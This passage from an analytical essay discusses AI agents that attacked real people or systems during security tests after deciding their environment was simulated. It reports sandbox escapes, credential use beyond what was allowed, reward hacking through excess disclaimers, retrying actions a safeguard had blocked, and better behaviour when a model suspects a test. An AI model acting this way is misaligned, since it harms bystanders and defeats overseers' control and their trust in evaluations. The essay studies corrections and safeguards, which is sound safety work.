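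An agent that notices a problem can ask for help, leave the decision to someone else or stop. According to Anthropic, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times, but the command for ending the exercise was broken. The agents in the four incidents also worked for hours without a message from a person.

Training can make an agent less willing to ask questions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that had been penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic's employees found that version much more usable. Such a penalty could also discourage useful questions, depending on how the trainer decides which ones are unnecessary. In the earlier nursing home example, it was worth asking a nurse to check everyone the care robot classified as asleep, although 98 of every 100 were. A trainer who penalised every check that found a sleeping resident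 would penalise 98% of them, and might teach the robot to stop asking. Judging each question by what the agent knew when it asked would avoid this. Anthropic does not say which method it used, and it reports no separate test of the penalty's effects.

### Admitting a mistake

The internal research model had decided that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. Anthropic told the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of the real internet, and asked whether this was biased. The model admitted at least some bias in every answer and admitted it fully in 60% of them. Only 28% of the answers included a revised conclusion that the environment was real.

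The concessions are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem, because the question described the bias before asking about it. A model that tends to agree with its user would concede whether or not the accusation was true. Anthropic could test for this by making the same accusation about a run in which the model had weighed the evidence fairly. The answers in which the model revised the conclusion are more informative, because it had to go beyond what the question suggested.

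Opus 4.7 stopped claiming it had permission as soon as Anthropic asked who had granted it. In one exchange, it had estimated a 95% probability that it was authorised just before it was asked, and it also listed actions it should not have taken, including one that had probably deleted a real user's account. The model could have checked who had granted permission before it attacked, since this required no new facts.

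Mythos 5, by contrast, was more likely to withdraw an admission of possible harm when challenged than to change its plans.

Developers cannot solve this problem just by rewarding models for admitting faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, learned to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training after finding this and other signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the task as intended. A model loses almost nothing by adding a disclaimer, but it may lose the reward for finishing the task if it abandons a plan.

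### Changing course

Järviniemi and colleagues compared what models said about the attack with what they did next. They took the summary that the system writes when it condenses the record of earlier work, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They either asked the model about the situation or let it continue for up to 50 turns while another program made up the results of its actions.

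With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task's limits. Even with all 16, it attacked in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, where one line saying the address was a live machine stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route. But Anthropic put that line in the latest output the model had received, while the British additions were spread through a long summary, so a correction's position may matter as much as its strength.

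Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

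The researchers ran 225 trials on each of ten models, and the models continued the attack in 42% of them. In the rest, the models stopped but usually did not undo what the agent had already done to the maintainer. If a care robot realised that it had left an unconscious woman alone, we would expect it to go back and call the nurse, not merely to leave no more residents alone. By that standard, many of the runs in which the models stopped were only partial corrections.

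An outside monitor can force a correction that an agent does not make itself, although the agent's biased reasoning can also persuade a monitor that reads it. Anthropic applied a safeguard from its coding product to the recorded incidents. The safeguard checks each action before it runs and, if the action breaks a rule, blocks it and gives a reason. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, which it seems to have used as information about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 treated the block more as an obstacle and often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which was also blocked.

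The safeguard would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, but the model responded well to a different change. Anthropic added an instruction saying that the model could end the task with a certain command, without penalty, if it believed that a failure in its environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid justification. The model quit within four turns every time it was replayed from the point where it discovered that its target was gone. It quit within ten turns in 40% of replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real.

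Without this option, when the model saw clear evidence that its targets were real, it had looked for others that might be simulated. Some of its persistence therefore came from having no accepted way to stop. It lacked a response that its situation called for, which is the problem Ross Ashby's law describes. The instruction added that response, but it also suggested that the environment might have failed. This was the correct explanation of the missing target, and the model might not have thought of it so readily on its own. The lower rate at the later point suggests that an agent should get permission to quit before it has invested much effort in another explanation.

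In August, Anthropic advised its outside testers to confirm that every task can be solved, because agents often go outside the limits of a task that can't be solved. It also advised them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has mistakenly left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact is false and gives the agent a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.

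### Keeping to the change

Anthropic tested how long a correction lasts by inserting a message into the record of Mythos 5's run, shortly before a harmful action. The message said that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope and told the model not to interact with any others. When the message was the last thing in the record, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the message, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without the message, the model never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model.

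Three turns is very few in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Most of the loss came with the first turn, so the figures do not show whether the effect would have kept fading or settled at around 40%.

The turns after the reminder came from the original run, in which Mythos 5 had received no reminder, so the results also do not quite show an agent obeying a reminder and then forgetting it. In the edited record, the agent appeared to have read its limits and ignored them, and the model may have continued in the same way. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it contributed to the model's biased reading of new evidence. If so, correcting an agent early should work better than correcting it late, because less of its own past conduct will be influencing it.

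Järviniemi and colleagues provide better evidence that corrections wear off. They took the 25 runs in which the summary contained all 16 clarifications, so the correction was in the record from the start, and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, the model answered more often that he was simulated, although the available evidence did not support this.

A simple remedy would be to repeat the limits before every action, so that the model always reads them last. Anthropic's replays tested only a single reminder, so the effect of constant repetition is uncertain. Repeated reminders might eventually stop influencing the model's behavior.

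An agent can also make its corrections last longer by writing them down. In one answer where the research model fully conceded its bias, it said it would rewrite its notes to record what it had actually verified. This is sensible for an agent that loses part of its record whenever the system condenses it, but inaccurate notes would preserve mistakes in the same way. The original summary of the British run described real people as "personas", and Järviniemi and colleagues had to replace such words with neutral ones before they could start their experiments.

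### Later models and the effect of training

Anthropic also built 12 simulated scenarios to measure biased reasoning in its models. Each model did every scenario five times, and another model scored each run from 1 (best) to 10. Seven models, from Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 to Opus 4.8, averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

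Anthropic says that biased reasoning has generally decreased over time. The two newest models in the comparison did best, but Mythos 5 did clearly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. The choice of scenarios may also exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic selected scenarios that had elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other released models, which tends to favour any model not used in the selection.

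The table compares these scores with results from three tests of conduct. Anthropic's capture-the-flag test could be solved only by going outside the task's stated limits, and the table gives the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package. In Anthropic's sandbox test, models could finish ordinary programming tasks only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, a sealed area they were supposed to stay in. The last column gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, based on 100 simulated security exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues.

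| Model | Average bias score | Severe harm, capture the flag | Tried to leave the sandbox | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | about 4.6 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4.0 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The newer models did better in every column. But the bias score predicts harmful conduct poorly: Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5 for bias but did severe harm less than half as often. The two models may differ in how readily they act on a convenient conclusion, or in how well they can carry out an attack. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of its runs reached the limit on the length of its record before the exercise ended.

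Replays of the real incidents gave similar results for the newer models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the British run from one point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In replays of the incident where the research model broke into a neighbouring computer, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 almost never held back from the harmful step. Yet when asked straight afterwards whether the reasoning in the record was biased, it nearly always said yes. A model can therefore be excellent at recognising bias when asked, even if it has just acted on that bias. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 5 was continuing a record that another model had written, and it may be easier for a model to criticise another's reasoning than its own.

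Training seems to explain part of the improvement. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, when its average bias score was 5.2. It then trained the copy with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that it had left out of the released model's training. The copy's score fell to 2.8, while the released model's fell to 4.1.

This is better evidence than a comparison between different models because both versions had the same origin. It may still not isolate the effect of the tasks, since Mythos 5's final training also included the penalty for unnecessary questions, and Anthropic does not say whether the copy's training did. Both scores fell, so some of the improvement did not come from the added tasks.

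Training can also make agents worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks on which models could cheat, or already had. The resulting model would take potentially harmful actions to complete its tasks. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models attacked in any.

The origin of Mythos 5's habit of calling things simulated is less clear, and Anthropic found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of its training runs, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake. The website or application really was fake, so the model was never trained on a case where this reasoning led it to harm somebody. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in a simulation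 whenever they are unsure. But these excuses became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, so training probably did not simply reward them.

Anthropic published the results of a larger test when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

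This is a large improvement in a few months. The figure for Mythos 5.1 also shows the risk of relying on any one test. In September, the model never tried to leave its simulated sandbox. The results do not contradict each other, because the tests had different tasks and definitions of failure, but somebody who had seen only the September result would have been much too confident in the model.

### Whether better scores mean better self-regulation

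A low rate of harmful actions does not always mean that an agent restrained itself. In the 100 security exercises, neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues read the reasons models gave for not completing an attack. GPT-5.5, like Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, mainly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task's limits. GPT-5.5's perfect score may therefore reflect limited ability more than restraint, and a more capable model with the same dispositions could do worse. The later GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver the code in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, later still, did so in 32%.

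GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, the model wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed it was dealing with real people, although its instructions prohibited the attacks in either case.

The main difficulty in interpreting the newer Claude models' results is that the models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of the security exercises, while the later models that did better mentioned it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. The same problem affects Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security, it voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than its recent predecessors, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour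 in real use harder to predict.

How much this matters depends on how often the model has the same suspicion at work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model breaks its limits in 3% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured rate will be:

0.96 × 3% + 0.04 × 30% ≈ 4%

If the model suspects a test equally often in real work, the rate there will also be about 4%, and the test will have been accurate even though the model's good behaviour depends on a mistaken belief. If it suspects a test in only 1% of real cases, the rate will be almost 30%. There is little public evidence on which case is closer to the truth. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. But that figure concerns a different developer's models, and a model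 can think that the world is simulated without thinking that somebody is testing its behaviour.

In the training experiment, the added tasks resembled the tests, since both gave the model goals it could not legitimately reach. The experiment therefore may not avoid the problem, even though both versions of Mythos 5 came from the same copy. The model may have learned to accept failure in general, or only to recognise this kind of test. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using tasks that become impossible in an unfamiliar way, for example through a fault that appears only after hours of useful work.

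They could also repeat the reminders and the offer to quit with the newer models. So far, Anthropic has used these methods on the agents involved in the incidents, while its replays with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly covered a single turn. A single turn can show whether a model takes a harmful step, but not whether it would return to its original plan a few turns after holding back.
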